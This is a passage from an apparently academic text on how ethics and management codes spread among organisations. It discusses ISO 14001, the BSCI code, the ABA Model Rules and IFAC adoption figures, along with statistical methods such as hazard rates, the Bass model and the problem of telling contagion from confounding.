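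Professionals do not always favour adoption. ISO 14001 encourages a firm to look for its own breaches of environmental law and record them, which creates evidence that a regulator or a plaintiff could use. American environmental lawyers wrote many articles about this danger. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a survey of American firms certified before 1999, in which 62 per cent said that uncertainty about how regulators would use the audits had been an obstacle, and 60 per cent named possible penalties for what they disclosed. Because the survey covered only certified firms, its figures exclude any firms that lawyers dissuaded from certification.

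Consultants, by contrast, had an incentive to encourage adoption, because many of those who had helped firms adopt ISO 9000, an older standard for quality management, could sell similar services for ISO 14001. Professional staff can therefore influence a company's decision in either direction, which makes the category too broad for a clear prediction. A company may adopt late if its lawyers handle the question, and early if it has a quality manager.

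### Peers and the trade press

Managers learn from their peers what a code is for and whether similar firms have one, partly through trade journals. Scheiber investigated whether changes in what an industry reads about codes coincide with changes in who adopts them. He tracked adoption of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI) code, which covers working conditions at suppliers, in the German textile and clothing industry. Studying one standard code made adoptions comparable, since companies that write their own codes mean very different things by "adopting" one.

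Only 11 companies adopted the BSCI code between 2003 and 2006. About 280 more companies, of a different kind, joined in the next four years.

| | Adopters in 2003–2006 | Adopters in 2007–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual turnover | €3.8 billion | €102 million |
| Average press articles in the two years before adoption | 501 | 21 |
| Sold to consumers | 100% | 22% |
| Had a strong brand | 82% | 5% |

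Campaigners had shown no interest in companies like those that adopted codes later. To find out what had changed for these companies, Scheiber read 158 articles from the industry's leading trade journal and the relevant parts of 12 annual reports from a trade association, covering 1997 to 2010. He recorded every reason for having a code that he found in them.

In the years up to 2002, 74 per cent of the reasons given for adopting codes concerned outside pressure, such as campaigns or possible regulation. One article from 1998 warned small retailers to prepare for awkward questions because H&M, C&A and Otto were already in trouble. By 2007–2010 the share had fallen to 30 per cent, while moral reasons had risen from 21 to 38 per cent and business reasons, such as more reliable suppliers, from 5 to 32 per cent. The share of texts that gave any reason at all also fell between these periods, from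 83 to 52 per cent, which Scheiber takes as a sign that readers had begun to regard codes as normal.

Much of this shift came before the rapid spread. By 2003–2006, the share of reasons concerning pressure had already dropped to 45 per cent. This fits Scheiber's view that small companies adopted the code once the trade press gave them a reason that applied to them. But with only three periods to compare, almost anything else that changed in the industry around 2006 would fit equally well. One obvious alternative is that suppliers adopted the code because their largest customers asked for it. Nearly four-fifths of the later adopters sold mainly to other businesses, and some of those businesses may have been the big retailers that had adopted the code first.

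The early adopters may also have influenced what the industry read. Representatives of highly visible firms held five of the seven seats on the trade association's board, and the association had promoted the BSCI code from the start. Scheiber notes that these firms stood to gain if the rest of the industry shared their costs and made their choice look normal. The apparent imitation may therefore have been partly the result of a campaign by the early adopters.

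### How the forces change as a code spreads

The German case suggests that a code can need one force to start spreading and another to reach most of an industry. Altura, Lawrence and Roman (2021), in *The Global Diffusion of Supply Chain Codes of Conduct*, tested this idea on more than 1,800 firms around the world between 2006 and 2015, using a model that allowed the causes of adoption to change over time. Strong labour institutions in a firm's home country, which they class as a non-market force, were critical to both starting and sustaining the spread. Market forces, such as investor scrutiny and brand risk, became important only later. They conclude that a market for responsible conduct can arise only after non-market institutions have set it in motion.

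This seems to conflict with the German evidence, in which exposed brands adopted codes first. This may be partly because Altura and colleagues compared firms from many countries, whereas Scheiber studied one country, where all the firms shared the same labour institutions, so he could not have detected the factor that mattered most in the larger study. The studies also cover different periods. By 2006 some of the famous brands had had codes for ten years, so a study that begins then can't show why they first adopted them.

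Altura and colleagues also found no significant effect of pressure from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), contrary to earlier research. The late start may explain this too, if NGOs did most of their campaigning in the 1990s. Campaigns may also have changed the behaviour of whole industries, in which case firms that were never targeted would have adopted codes as readily as those that were.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho could start earlier, because ISO published figures for its environmental standard, ISO 14001, from the first year. They counted certified facilities in 139 countries from 1996 to 2006 and split the period at the end of 2000, when half of United Nations members had at least one. ISO 14001 is not an ethics code. It requires a firm to have an environmental policy, targets and regular reviews, but apart from a commitment to obey the law it sets no level of performance. An outside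 auditor can certify the result, at a cost of roughly $50,000 to $200,000 or more. Adopting the standard therefore demands more than a signature, though some of the same forces should apply.

The table gives coefficients from their fullest model, which also controls for the size of each economy, foreign investment and the previous year's certificates. A positive coefficient means countries with more of the factor had more certificates. "Unclear" marks coefficients that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

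| Factor in each country | 1996–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Government commitment to the environment | 0.24 | 0.08 (unclear) |
| Part in designing the standard | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Number of international NGOs | 0.25 | 0.09 (unclear) |
| Certificates among trading partners | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Certificates among trade competitors | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Environmental law firms per head | −0.04 | 0.01 (unclear) |
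| Share of the world's ISO 9000 certificates | 0.01 (unclear) | 0.02 |
| Certificates in bordering countries | 0.01 (unclear) | 0.07 |

The factors have different units, so the numbers can be compared along a row but not down a column. Taking part in the design is a yes-or-no factor, and its coefficient of 0.64 means that participating countries had about 1.9 times as many certificates as otherwise similar ones. Delmas and Montes-Sancho write that this effect shrank in the second period. The coefficient fell from 1.33 to 0.90 in a smaller model but barely changed in the full model.

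They conclude that coercive forces such as government matter more at first, and that professional norms and imitation matter more later. The evidence is stronger for the second half of this claim. If we use their standard errors and treat the two periods as independent, the fall in the effect of government commitment is only about 1.2 times its margin of error, which could easily be chance. The rise in the effect of trade competitors is nearly five times its margin. The lawyers' resistance also seems to have faded, probably because the lawsuits they had warned about didn't happen.

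Both studies find that the causes of adoption change over time, and that governments or labour institutions matter early. They disagree about when commercial pressure starts to matter. Altura and colleagues found that it emerged later, while certificates among trading partners were already associated with adoption in the first five years of ISO 14001. This may be because a factory can lose an export order over a missing certificate long before investors begin to ask about codes. The ISO 14001 results also describe countries rather than individual firms, so finding many certificates in countries with many NGOs doesn't show that the NGOs persuaded firms to adopt the standard.

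### Do organisations adopt codes because they work?

Organisations might adopt codes simply because they are useful, in which case none of these forces would be needed to explain adoption. A code might benefit the organisation by preventing theft or costly lawsuits, or benefit the public by reducing pollution or fraud. Only the first kind of benefit would give a self-interested firm a reason to adopt a code without pressure. Cressey and Moore found that the codes in their sample focused more on misconduct likely to reduce a firm's profits than on similar misconduct that might increase them. For example, an employee who takes bribes from a supplier costs the firm money, but one who bribes a customer may increase its revenue.

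That could be because managers wrote codes to protect the firm from its own staff, or because outsiders demanded a code and managers chose the contents that suited them. It also does not show that the codes reduced theft.

Firms that had adopted ISO 14001 by 2001 can't have been responding to published evidence that it worked. Delmas and Montes-Sancho note that its benefits were still unclear seven years after its creation, and that as of 2001 no study had documented any efficiency gains from it. By then there were nearly 40,000 certificates. Some managers may have had private evidence, or may simply have believed that it would work.

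Pressure and usefulness are also hard to separate in principle, because pressure can make a code useful. Under the sentencing guidelines, a compliance programme may save a convicted company millions of dollars even if the programme has never prevented a crime. Similarly, a certificate is worth having if it wins an order from Ford. Researchers can instead test whether organisations would want a code if nobody outside could see it or reward them for it.

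To test whether usefulness or outside pressure matters more, a researcher could compare the size of each organisation's problem with its visibility. If firms adopt codes mainly because they are useful, those with a lot of theft or many accidents should adopt early even when the public has never heard of them. If pressure matters more, well-known firms should adopt early even when they have little misconduct to prevent. The German adopters followed the second pattern at first, but Scheiber had no measure of conditions at each company's suppliers, and the big brands may have had the worst problems as well as the most publicity.

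Codes that firms keep to themselves would be good evidence of usefulness, since they do little for a firm's reputation. So would a record of firms dropping a code that didn't help, or spending more on one that did. The most convincing evidence would come from organisations that are no longer under pressure to have a code. When a listed company goes private and no longer reports to the SEC, section 406 stops applying to it. If such companies keep training their staff and enforcing their codes, they probably find them useful, although some may continue because their lenders or customers insist. If they let the codes lapse, the disclosure rule was probably their main reason for having them.

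## Measuring how fast a code spreads

A researcher studying why some organisations adopted a code before others needs to know when each one adopted it and which organisations could have adopted it but didn't. Published adoption rates often leave one of these unclear, and a small change in the counting method can change the rate more than several years of real adoption.

### What goes into an adoption rate

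Any adoption rate depends on decisions about who could adopt the code, what act counts as adopting it, and which version an organisation must adopt. The ABA's Model Rules for lawyers show how much each decision affects the rate.

The American Bar Association's *Jurisdictions That Have Adopted the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018) lists 49 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, with the date each first adopted the rules. It also includes Puerto Rico, with a note that it had not adopted them, but leaves out California, which hadn't adopted them either when the ABA updated the list in March 2018. Anyone who took the list as complete would conclude that 53 of 54 jurisdictions had adopted the rules and would miss California, which had more than 250,000 lawyers according to the State Bar of California's *The State Bar will implement nearly 70 new Rules of Professional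 Conduct* (2018).

California also shows why it matters which act counts as adoption. The State Bar's trustees approved the new rules in March 2017, the state's supreme court approved most of them on 10 May 2018, and they took effect on 1 November 2018. A researcher could defend any of these dates, and the first and last are 20 months apart. She could also argue that California has not adopted the Model Rules at all. The National Law Review (2018) counted it as joining the 49 other states, but Hinshaw's *California Adopts New Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018), a law firm alert, points out that the state took the ABA's numbering and organisation while many of its rules remain distinct.

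The American Bar Association (ABA) issued its Canons in 1908, a Model Code in 1969 and the Model Rules in 1983, and it has amended the Model Rules many times since. A state that had not adopted the 1983 rules could still have had an adequate earlier code. The ABA's list records only first adoption, so a state that adopted the rules in 1984 and ignored every later amendment still counts as an adopter. IFAC, the accountants' federation, checks whether a country has the current version, so a country that doesn't update its code can lose its status.

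### The adoption curve and the hazard rate

Suppose the trade association that Calder Pigments belongs to has 100 members. Ten sign its code in the first year and another 18 in the second. The adoption curve, F(t), is the share of possible adopters that have adopted by time t, so it is 0.10 after one year and 0.28 after two.

The hazard rate is the probability that an organisation adopts in a given period if it has not adopted before. To estimate it, divide the number of new adopters by the number that had not yet adopted when the period began. In the second year this is 18 out of 90, or 20 per cent. Written in terms of the curve, the hazard in year t is

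h(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

The curve can look almost flat even when the hazard has not fallen. If only ten members have yet to sign by the eighth year and two of them do, the curve rises by just two points. But the hazard is still 20 per cent, so the remaining members are as willing to sign as the others were in year two. A researcher who looked only at the curve might conclude that the code had lost its appeal.

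### The Model Rules from 1984 to 2018

The ABA's dates allow the same calculation for a real code. The table covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and omits years in which none of them adopted the rules. California's date is that of the court's order.

| Year | New adopters | Had not adopted when the year began | Hazard | F(t) at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2 | 51 | 4% | 4% |
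| 1985 | 7 | 49 | 14% | 18% |
| 1986 | 10 | 42 | 24% | 37% |
| 1987 | 6 | 32 | 19% | 49% |
| 1988 | 5 | 26 | 19% | 59% |
| 1989 | 2 | 21 | 10% | 63% |
| 1990 | 4 | 19 | 21% | 71% |
| 1992 | 1 | 15 | 7% | 73% |
| 1993 | 2 | 14 | 14% | 76% |
| 1997 | 1 | 12 | 8% | 78% |
| 1999 | 2 | 11 | 18% | 82% |
| 2000 | 1 | 9 | 11% | 84% |
| 2002 | 1 | 8 | 13% | 86% |
| 2005 | 3 | 7 | 43% | 92% |
| 2006 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 94% |
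| 2008 | 1 | 3 | 33% | 96% |
| 2009 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The rules took between four and five years to reach half of the 51 adopters, with Kansas becoming the 26th in January 1988. By the end of 1993 they had reached three-quarters. The remaining 12 jurisdictions, including New York (2008) and California, took another 25 years.

The hazards for single years are unreliable once few states remain. The 43 per cent in 2005 comes from three states out of seven. One of them is Oregon, whose date of 1 January looks more like the day its rules took effect than the day anyone approved them. If Oregon approved them in 2004, the hazard for 2005 falls to 33 per cent and the hazard for 2004 rises from zero to 14 per cent.

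Pooling the years gives steadier rates. A state-year is one year in which a state could have adopted the rules. From 1984 to 1990 there were 36 adoptions in 240 state-years, a hazard of 15 per cent a year. The hazard fell to 5 per cent from 1991 to 2004 (eight adoptions in 153 state-years), then rose to 32 per cent from 2005 to 2009 (six in 19). The ABA's substantial revision of the Model Rules in 2002 may have given the remaining states a reason to reconsider, though six adoptions are too few to be sure that the rise wasn't chance.

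### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model of how households take up new goods such as televisions, and researchers have since applied it to many other things that spread. It makes the hazard depend on how many have already adopted:

h(t) = p + qF(t)

The parameter p is the hazard when nobody has adopted yet. It covers everything that would lead an organisation to adopt regardless of what others do, such as a law or a conviction that the code is right. The parameter q is how much the hazard would rise as the share of adopters went from zero to one. Bass called p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation.

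In a group of 100 firms where p is 0.02 and q is 0.4, the yearly hazard is 2 per cent before any firm has adopted, so about two adopt in the first year. When half have adopted, the hazard is 22 per cent, and about 11 of the remaining 50 adopt over the next year. When 90 have adopted, the hazard is 38 per cent, but only ten firms are left, so about four adopt. New adoptions start slowly, peak after roughly seven years and then decline, which gives the cumulative curve an S shape. If q is zero, the hazard stays constant and the curve is steepest at the start.

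For continuous time, the share that adopts per year is the hazard multiplied by the share that has yet to adopt:

dF/dt = [p + qF(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

Starting from no adopters, this has the solution

F(t) = [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]

A researcher can use it to estimate p and q from a series of adoption dates. However, the names Bass gave them don't establish why organisations adopted. Anything that raises the hazard while adoption is growing will produce a positive q, so an S-shaped curve doesn't by itself show that organisations copied one another.

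Adoption of the Model Rules began much as the model predicts, with hazards of 4, 14 and 24 per cent in the first three years. A line through the first and third years gives a p of about 0.04 and a q of about 1.1. With these values, the hazard should have been above 80 per cent at the start of 1991, when 71 per cent of jurisdictions had adopted, but none of the remaining 15 adopted that year. Changing the parameters does not help, because the model's hazard can never fall when q is positive, and the actual hazard fell from 15 per cent in the 1980s to 5 per cent in the 1990s and early 2000s.

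The simplest explanation is that states differed from the start. If 36 of them each had a 30 per cent chance of adopting in any year and the other 15 had a 5 per cent chance, the overall hazard would begin at about 23 per cent. It would fall towards 5 per cent as the likelier states adopted and left the calculation, even though no state's own chance had changed. The Bass model treats all possible adopters as alike, which was never very plausible for 51 jurisdictions with different courts and different existing codes.

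### Event-history regression and late adopters

Event-history regression lets the hazard differ between organisations. The researcher makes a table with one row for each organisation in each period when it could still have adopted the code. Each row records whether the organisation adopted the code in that period and anything that might have influenced the decision, such as the organisation's size or whether a neighbour had already adopted. For the Model Rules, this table would have 421 rows, one per state per year, and 51 of them would record an adoption.

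In a common version, due to the statistician David Cox, the hazard of organisation i is

h_i(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), can rise and fall over time in any way, so the method can accommodate the slump of the 1990s. Each x is a characteristic of the organisation that may change from year to year, and each b measures that characteristic's influence. If exp(b) for having a neighbour that has adopted is 1.5, an organisation with such a neighbour has 1.5 times the hazard of an otherwise similar organisation without one. A yearly chance of adoption of 10 per cent would become about 15 per cent.

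The method also includes organisations that have not adopted a code when the data end, which statisticians call censored. Their waiting time is unknown, but it is at least as long as the period of observation. In the regression, a censored organisation supplies one row for each year it was observed without adopting.

Leaving out organisations that have not yet adopted a code makes it seem to spread faster than it does. For example, the 36 jurisdictions that had adopted the Model Rules by the end of 1990 took an average of 3.8 years, counting in calendar years from 1983. The average for all 51 was 8.3 years, but nobody could have known that until 2018. A researcher in 1990 could not have corrected the estimate by assuming that the other 15 would never adopt, because all of them later did.

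Organisations can also enter the analysis late. If a country's accountancy body joins IFAC in 2020, the analysis should count that country's years from 2020, because it was not subject to IFAC's requests before then. The standard method also assumes that each organisation adopts only once. If organisations can lapse and adopt again, the researcher needs a second hazard for lapsing.

### A small amendment spreads at the same pace

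In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to its rule on competence, adding that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Because this changed only a few words of a code that nearly every state already had, one might expect it to spread much faster than the code did.

LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, a running list on a legal technology blog, gives a date for every adopter except Montana. The next table compares those dates with the ABA's. Both columns count adopters among the 50 states and the District of Columbia at the end of each calendar year after the ABA acted. Arizona appears under 2014 because its change took effect on January 1, 2015.

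| Years after the ABA acted | Adopters of the Model Rules (1983) | Adopters of the technology amendment (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 25 | 26 |
| 5 | 30 | 32 |
| 7 | 36 | 37 |
| 9 | 37 | 39 |
| 13 | 39 | 40 |

The two curves are almost the same, so the pace may depend mostly on how often each state revises its rules, and hardly at all on how much it is asked to change. Massachusetts offers some support for this, because its highest court announced that it would accept the amendment but held back the formal order until it had decided on other rules in the same package. Still, the resemblance could be chance, and the states adopted the two changes in a different order. New Jersey was the first state to adopt the Model Rules but is not on the list for the amendment, while Ohio and New York were among the last to adopt the rules but among the first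 21 to adopt the amendment. These three states don't fit the explanation that some states are simply quick and others slow.

The list also shows how adoption data can miss recent adoptions while they are still being collected. In March 2015 LawNext counted 13 states, but by the dates now on the list, 14 had adopted the amendment by the middle of that month. The missing state was Utah, which approved it on 3 March but was not added to the list until December. Indiana approved it in July 2017 but was not recorded until the following March. Because of such delays, the most recent part of an adoption curve will usually be too low, which is easy to mistake for a real slowdown.

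Deciding which act to count as adoption was awkward here too. LawNext dates New York's adoption from a vote of the state's bar association, but Virginia's from the state supreme court's approval in December 2015, although Virginia's bar council had voted in favour that February. Both choices can be justified, because different bodies control the text in the two states. A researcher who counted bar votes throughout would get an earlier date for Virginia, and perhaps for other states.

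### Why the accountants' adoption rate fell

According to IFAC, the share of jurisdictions that had fully adopted the international accountancy code fell from 61 per cent in its 2017 report to 50 per cent in its 2019 and 2022 reports, and to 42 per cent at the end of 2023. Very little of this decline is due to countries abandoning the code.

IFAC's *Methodology for Assessing Adoption* sets out the current criteria. A jurisdiction has "adopted" the code if it has adopted the whole of the version in effect at the time of the assessment, for all professional accountants. It has "partially adopted" the code in any of these cases:

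- It has adopted an earlier version in full, from 2018 or later, for all professional accountants.
- It has adopted a version from 2018 or later in full, but only for part of the profession.
- It has adopted some but not all of the current requirements.

The "not adopted" rating covers both jurisdictions whose version of the code dates from before 2018 and those whose national standards have not converged with the international code.

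IFAC's test for adoption was easier in the 2017 report, when it counted any jurisdiction that had fully adopted the 2009 code or a later one. A country that had adopted the whole 2016 edition for all its accountants would have met that test, but it would not count as having adopted the code under today's criteria.

The counts below come from IFAC's successive reports. The totals for the last two rows are sums of its categories.

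| Date of the figures | Jurisdictions | Adopted | Partially adopted | Not adopted | Version required for "adopted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 80 | 49 (61%) | 29 (36%) | 2 (3%) | 2009 or later |
| September 2019 | 130 | 63 (48%) | 61 (47%) | 6 (5%) | 2016 |
| End of 2021 | 136 | 68 (50%) | 62 (46%) | 6 (4%) | Latest in effect |
| End of 2023 | 137 | 58 (42%) | 73 (53%) | 6 (4%) | 2022 |

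The shares for 2019 differ from those IFAC published. IFAC's 2024 report gives them as 50 per cent adopted, 44 per cent partially adopted and 6 per cent not adopted, but its counts of 63, 61 and 6 work out at 48, 47 and 5 per cent. The mismatch dates from the original 2019 report, which printed the 50, 44 and 6 per cent figures in a chart and counts of 63, 60 and 7 in a regional table. No category differs by more than four jurisdictions, but the differences affect the trend. The published shares show no change in adoption between 2019 and 2021, whereas the counts show a rise of about two points. Both then show a fall of eight points.

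Between 2017 and 2019 both the sample and the required version of the code changed. If all 49 of the original adopters kept their status, only 14 of the 50 jurisdictions that IFAC added can have been adopters, or 28 per cent. That would be surprisingly low, given that IFAC had described its first 80 jurisdictions as a representative sample. It seems more likely that some of the original adopters failed to meet the new requirement. IFAC introduced it on 15 July 2017, two weeks after the cut-off for that year's report, when new rules took effect on what accountants should do if they discover that a client or employer has broken the law. Twenty of the jurisdictions in the 2017 report were obvious candidates to lose their status, because they had aligned their codes with the 2009 version or a later one but did not seem to have any process for keeping up with changes.

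The 2017 report shows how much a measured adoption rate can depend on which version counts, although the example concerns IFAC's auditing standards. IFAC tightened its definition of adoption for these in April 2017, so it judged 67 jurisdictions by the old definition and 13 by the new one. It found that 56 of the 67 had adopted the standards (84 per cent), but only seven of the 13 (54 per cent). Four of the other six had adopted an older version that would probably have met the old definition. Counting those four raises the second group's rate to 11 out of 13 (85 per cent), about the same as the first group's.

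Not every figure labelled 2019 reflects the tighter test for the ethics code. The assessments in that report date from 2015 to 2019, and Austria's is from 2015. IFAC says it used the 2016 edition in the lead-up to the report, but it can't have applied that edition to a 2015 assessment unless it later revised the result.

Growth in the sample can't explain the fall after 2021, because only one jurisdiction was added while the number of adopters dropped by ten. IFAC's explanation, that countries are slow to catch up with frequent revisions, is convincing but incomplete. The number of jurisdictions rated "not adopted" stayed at six, so the losses from the top category went into "partially adopted", where a country that falls a version behind would go. But some countries may have caught up in the same period. The net loss of ten could be ten countries falling behind, or 25 falling behind and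 15 catching up, and only the records for each country would show which.

"Partially adopted" also covers jurisdictions with different problems. Of the 29 with that rating in 2017, seven used a version from before 2009 and seven had left out some requirements. In another seven, the IFAC member had adopted the code but another body with authority over ethics had not. In four, it was unclear whether accountants outside the member body had to follow any code, and in the last four, IFAC could not tell which version was in use. Better information alone might have changed the rating of up to eight of the 29.

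Figures on the method of adoption are just as hard to compare. In 2017 IFAC found that two jurisdictions used convergence, and it saw a movement towards adopting the international text directly. Two years later it reported that 37 per cent of jurisdictions used convergence. The first figure covered only the 49 jurisdictions rated as adopters and the second covered all 130, so they don't show a sudden shift towards convergence.

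The figures for the end of 2023 appear to be IFAC's latest for the whole world. In October 2025, IFAC announced a report on the Middle East and North Africa and said that nearly all jurisdictions there had taken steps to align with the ethics code and other international standards (IFAC, 2025). Taking steps is a much looser test than full adoption. In 2019, IFAC already rated all ten Middle Eastern jurisdictions as at least partial adopters of the ethics code, and nine of them as at least partial adopters of the international financial reporting standards. The 2025 statement could therefore be true even if there has been no progress since 2019.

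The required version is about to change again. IESBA's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025), from the board that writes the code, says that most of the new provisions on sustainability and on using outside experts take effect on 15 December 2026. IFAC's *Key Revisions to the Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 2026* (2026) confirms that members' duties extend to the sustainability changes, and says that guidance on a transitional method for assessing them will follow later in the year. Without such a method, a country that is fully up to date could drop to "partially adopted" as soon as the new provisions take effect.

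## Telling imitation from other causes of spread

Imitation can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, because each new adopter gives the rest another example to follow. But the same curve can appear when no organisation copies another, so its shape alone is not enough to identify imitation.

### An S-shaped curve without imitation

Suppose every year one more large customer of the chemical industry asks all its suppliers to sign a code. Calder Pigments and the other suppliers never find out whether their rivals have signed. Each firm signs once the number of customers asking reaches its own threshold, which is low for a firm that worries about losing orders and high for one that hates paperwork. The thresholds are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of firms have a threshold between 7 and 13.

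| Year | Customers asking | Share of firms that have signed | Hazard in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 1% |
| 7 | 7 | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 21% |
| 13 | 13 | 84% | 37% |

The pressure rises in a straight line, but adoption follows an S-shaped curve because most firms have thresholds near the middle and few have very low or very high ones. The chance that a firm that hasn't yet signed will do so in a given year also rises roughly in line with the share of firms that have already signed. A researcher who fitted the Bass model to years 4 and 13 would get a "coefficient of imitation" of about 0.5, even though imitation is impossible in this industry.

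Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, note that a product's sales follow the same curve if its price falls steadily and the most that people will pay for it is normally distributed. They also repeat Max Weber's point that people who put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower are reacting to the rain and not to each other.

Researchers call it contagion when earlier adoptions make others more likely to adopt. A firm may learn from an adopter that a code exists or that it reduced accidents. It may feel uncomfortable because firms it respects have signed, or fear that rivals will gain an advantage. The code may also become more useful as more firms adopt it, for instance because trainers start to offer courses on it. Van den Bulte and Lilien warn that these different reasons often look identical in the data. Before trying to separate them, a researcher has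 to show that contagion occurred.

### The reflection problem

Comparing groups of firms, rather than dates, can't by itself show that firms influenced each other, even if they are more likely to have a code in countries where most other firms have one. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem, and in the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell from the movements alone whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both.

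The algebra is short. Let y be the chance that a firm has adopted a code, m the average adoption in its country, and z the strictness of the national regulator. A simple model is

y = βm + γz

where β is the influence of other firms and γ is the direct effect of the regulator. All firms in a country have the same regulator, so averaging over them gives m = βm + γz, and therefore

m = γz / (1 − β)

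We can estimate γ/(1 − β) from the data, but not γ (the regulator's direct effect) or β (the effect of other firms' adoption) separately. Suppose adoption is 40 percentage points higher where the regulator is one grade stricter. If β is zero, the regulator causes the whole difference directly. If β is 0.5, the regulator adds 20 points directly, and firms' responses to each other's adoption add another 10, then 5, and so on, which also sums to 40. Both explanations predict the same adoption rate in every country, so a larger sample wouldn't distinguish them.

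The researcher has a better chance if some causes of adoption differ between firms in the same country. If z is instead each firm's own accident record, the researcher can find γ by comparing firms with different records in the same country, and can find how much a firm's peers add by comparing countries with different average records. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, shows that this works only if the records and the groups are moderately related. If the average record is the same in every country, there are no differences between countries to compare, and if all firms in a country have the same record, the original problem returns.

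This solution also assumes that a neighbour's accidents affect a firm's decision only by changing whether the neighbour adopts a code. That may be false, since a spill at a neighbour could frighten Calder into signing a code even if the neighbour never signs one.

The researcher also has to know whose behaviour each firm watches. Calder might follow other firms on its river, its direct competitors, or other suppliers to the same customer. Manski proved that data on behaviour can't show which group a firm follows. If the researcher groups firms by country and size, and size is the only other cause she considers, a model in which each firm matches its group's average will fit any data she collects.

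Dates of adoption help a little, because a firm that signed a code in 2005 can't have copied one that signed in 2006. But they don't show that the later firm copied the earlier one, since a common cause may have reached the earlier firm first.

### Similar firms in similar surroundings

The researcher may also find that firms with a shared director tend to sign codes soon after each other. The director may have carried the idea from one board to the next, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two other explanations that are almost always possible. Similar people tend to form ties, which is called homophily, and people with ties also tend to share surroundings.

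*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. If Joey jumps off a bridge and Ian follows, Joey's example may have inspired him. But they may also have become friends because they both enjoy danger, or the bridge may be collapsing. The difference matters in practice because stopping Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example was the cause.

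For firms, the hidden similarity might be cautious owners. If cautious owners are more likely to want a code signed and also tend to choose the same directors, then a rival that shares a director with Calder and signs the code probably has cautious owners, and so does Calder. The rival's adoption therefore predicts Calder's, even if Calder's board has never heard of it. Shalizi and Thomas prove that no analysis of observed behaviour can separate such similarity from real influence without further assumptions. Controlling for each firm's past behaviour doesn't solve the problem. The researcher would have to measure either the traits that affect adoption or the traits that affect who has ties with whom.

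Even very good data may omit some of these traits. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an instant messaging service by Aral and colleagues (2009), who matched users on 46 characteristics before comparing those whose contacts had adopted a new online service with those whose contacts had not. The effect of any other trait that influenced both friendship and adoption would still have been counted as contagion. Few studies of ethics codes have close to 46 measurements of each firm, and caution would be hard to measure anyway.

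Some researchers test for influence using ties that run in only one direction. Small firms may watch the market leader while the leader ignores them, so if the leader's adoption predicts theirs but theirs doesn't predict the leader's, that looks like influence. Shalizi and Thomas found the same kind of asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the watched differ systematically from their watchers and a hidden trait affects some members more than others. Market leaders do differ systematically from small firms, so the test seems particularly risky here.

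A more promising approach is to find ties that could not have influenced the decision to sign. For example, some pairs of firms may have begun to share a director only after both had signed. If those pairs signed as close together in time as pairs that already shared one, similarity is probably enough to explain the pattern. The comparison fails if signing the code brought the firms together, as it might if they met at the association's ethics workshops. Shalizi's reading list, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, includes a later method by him and McFowland (2023) that infers hidden traits from the pattern of ties. An association with 100 members may have too few ties for this method.

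### The doctors who prescribed a new antibiotic

*Medical Innovation* (1966) became the classic evidence for contagion, the spread of new practices through personal contact. In it, Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up the antibiotic tetracycline. They used prescription records to find out when each doctor first prescribed it, and asked the doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussion.

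Van den Bulte and Lilien pointed out that analyses of these data had left out the drug companies' marketing. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, and its salesmen visited doctors constantly. To measure this marketing, Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the advertising pages in three widely read medical journals. They then reanalysed the data for 121 of the doctors over 17 months, during which 105 of them adopted the drug.

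Their event-history model related each doctor's chance of adopting in a given month to the doctor's characteristics, the season, and how many relevant colleagues had already adopted. They defined relevant colleagues in two ways: as the doctor's direct contacts, and as doctors with similar contacts, who might be competing for the same status. For each definition they used their own measure and one by the sociologist Ronald Burt. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that a doctor's odds of adopting were twice as high if all relevant colleagues had adopted as if none had.

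| Colleagues who might influence the doctor | Without advertising in the model | With advertising in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct contacts (Burt's measure) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Doctors with similar contacts | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Doctors with similar contacts (Burt's measure) | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All four estimates of contagion were statistically significant when the analysis left out advertising, though the first only at the 10 per cent level, and none was significant once advertising was included. Van den Bulte and Lilien concluded that the earlier evidence of contagion was spurious and that Lederle's marketing had been the main cause of the spread.

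The reanalysis weakens the earlier evidence for contagion more than it supports marketing as the explanation. The advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, so it can't show whether doctors who saw more advertisements adopted sooner. Controlling for anything else that built up over the same months, such as favourable articles in the medical press, might also have removed the contagion effect. But the reanalysis shows that doctors with more exposure to earlier adopters were not reliably quicker to adopt than other doctors in the same month.

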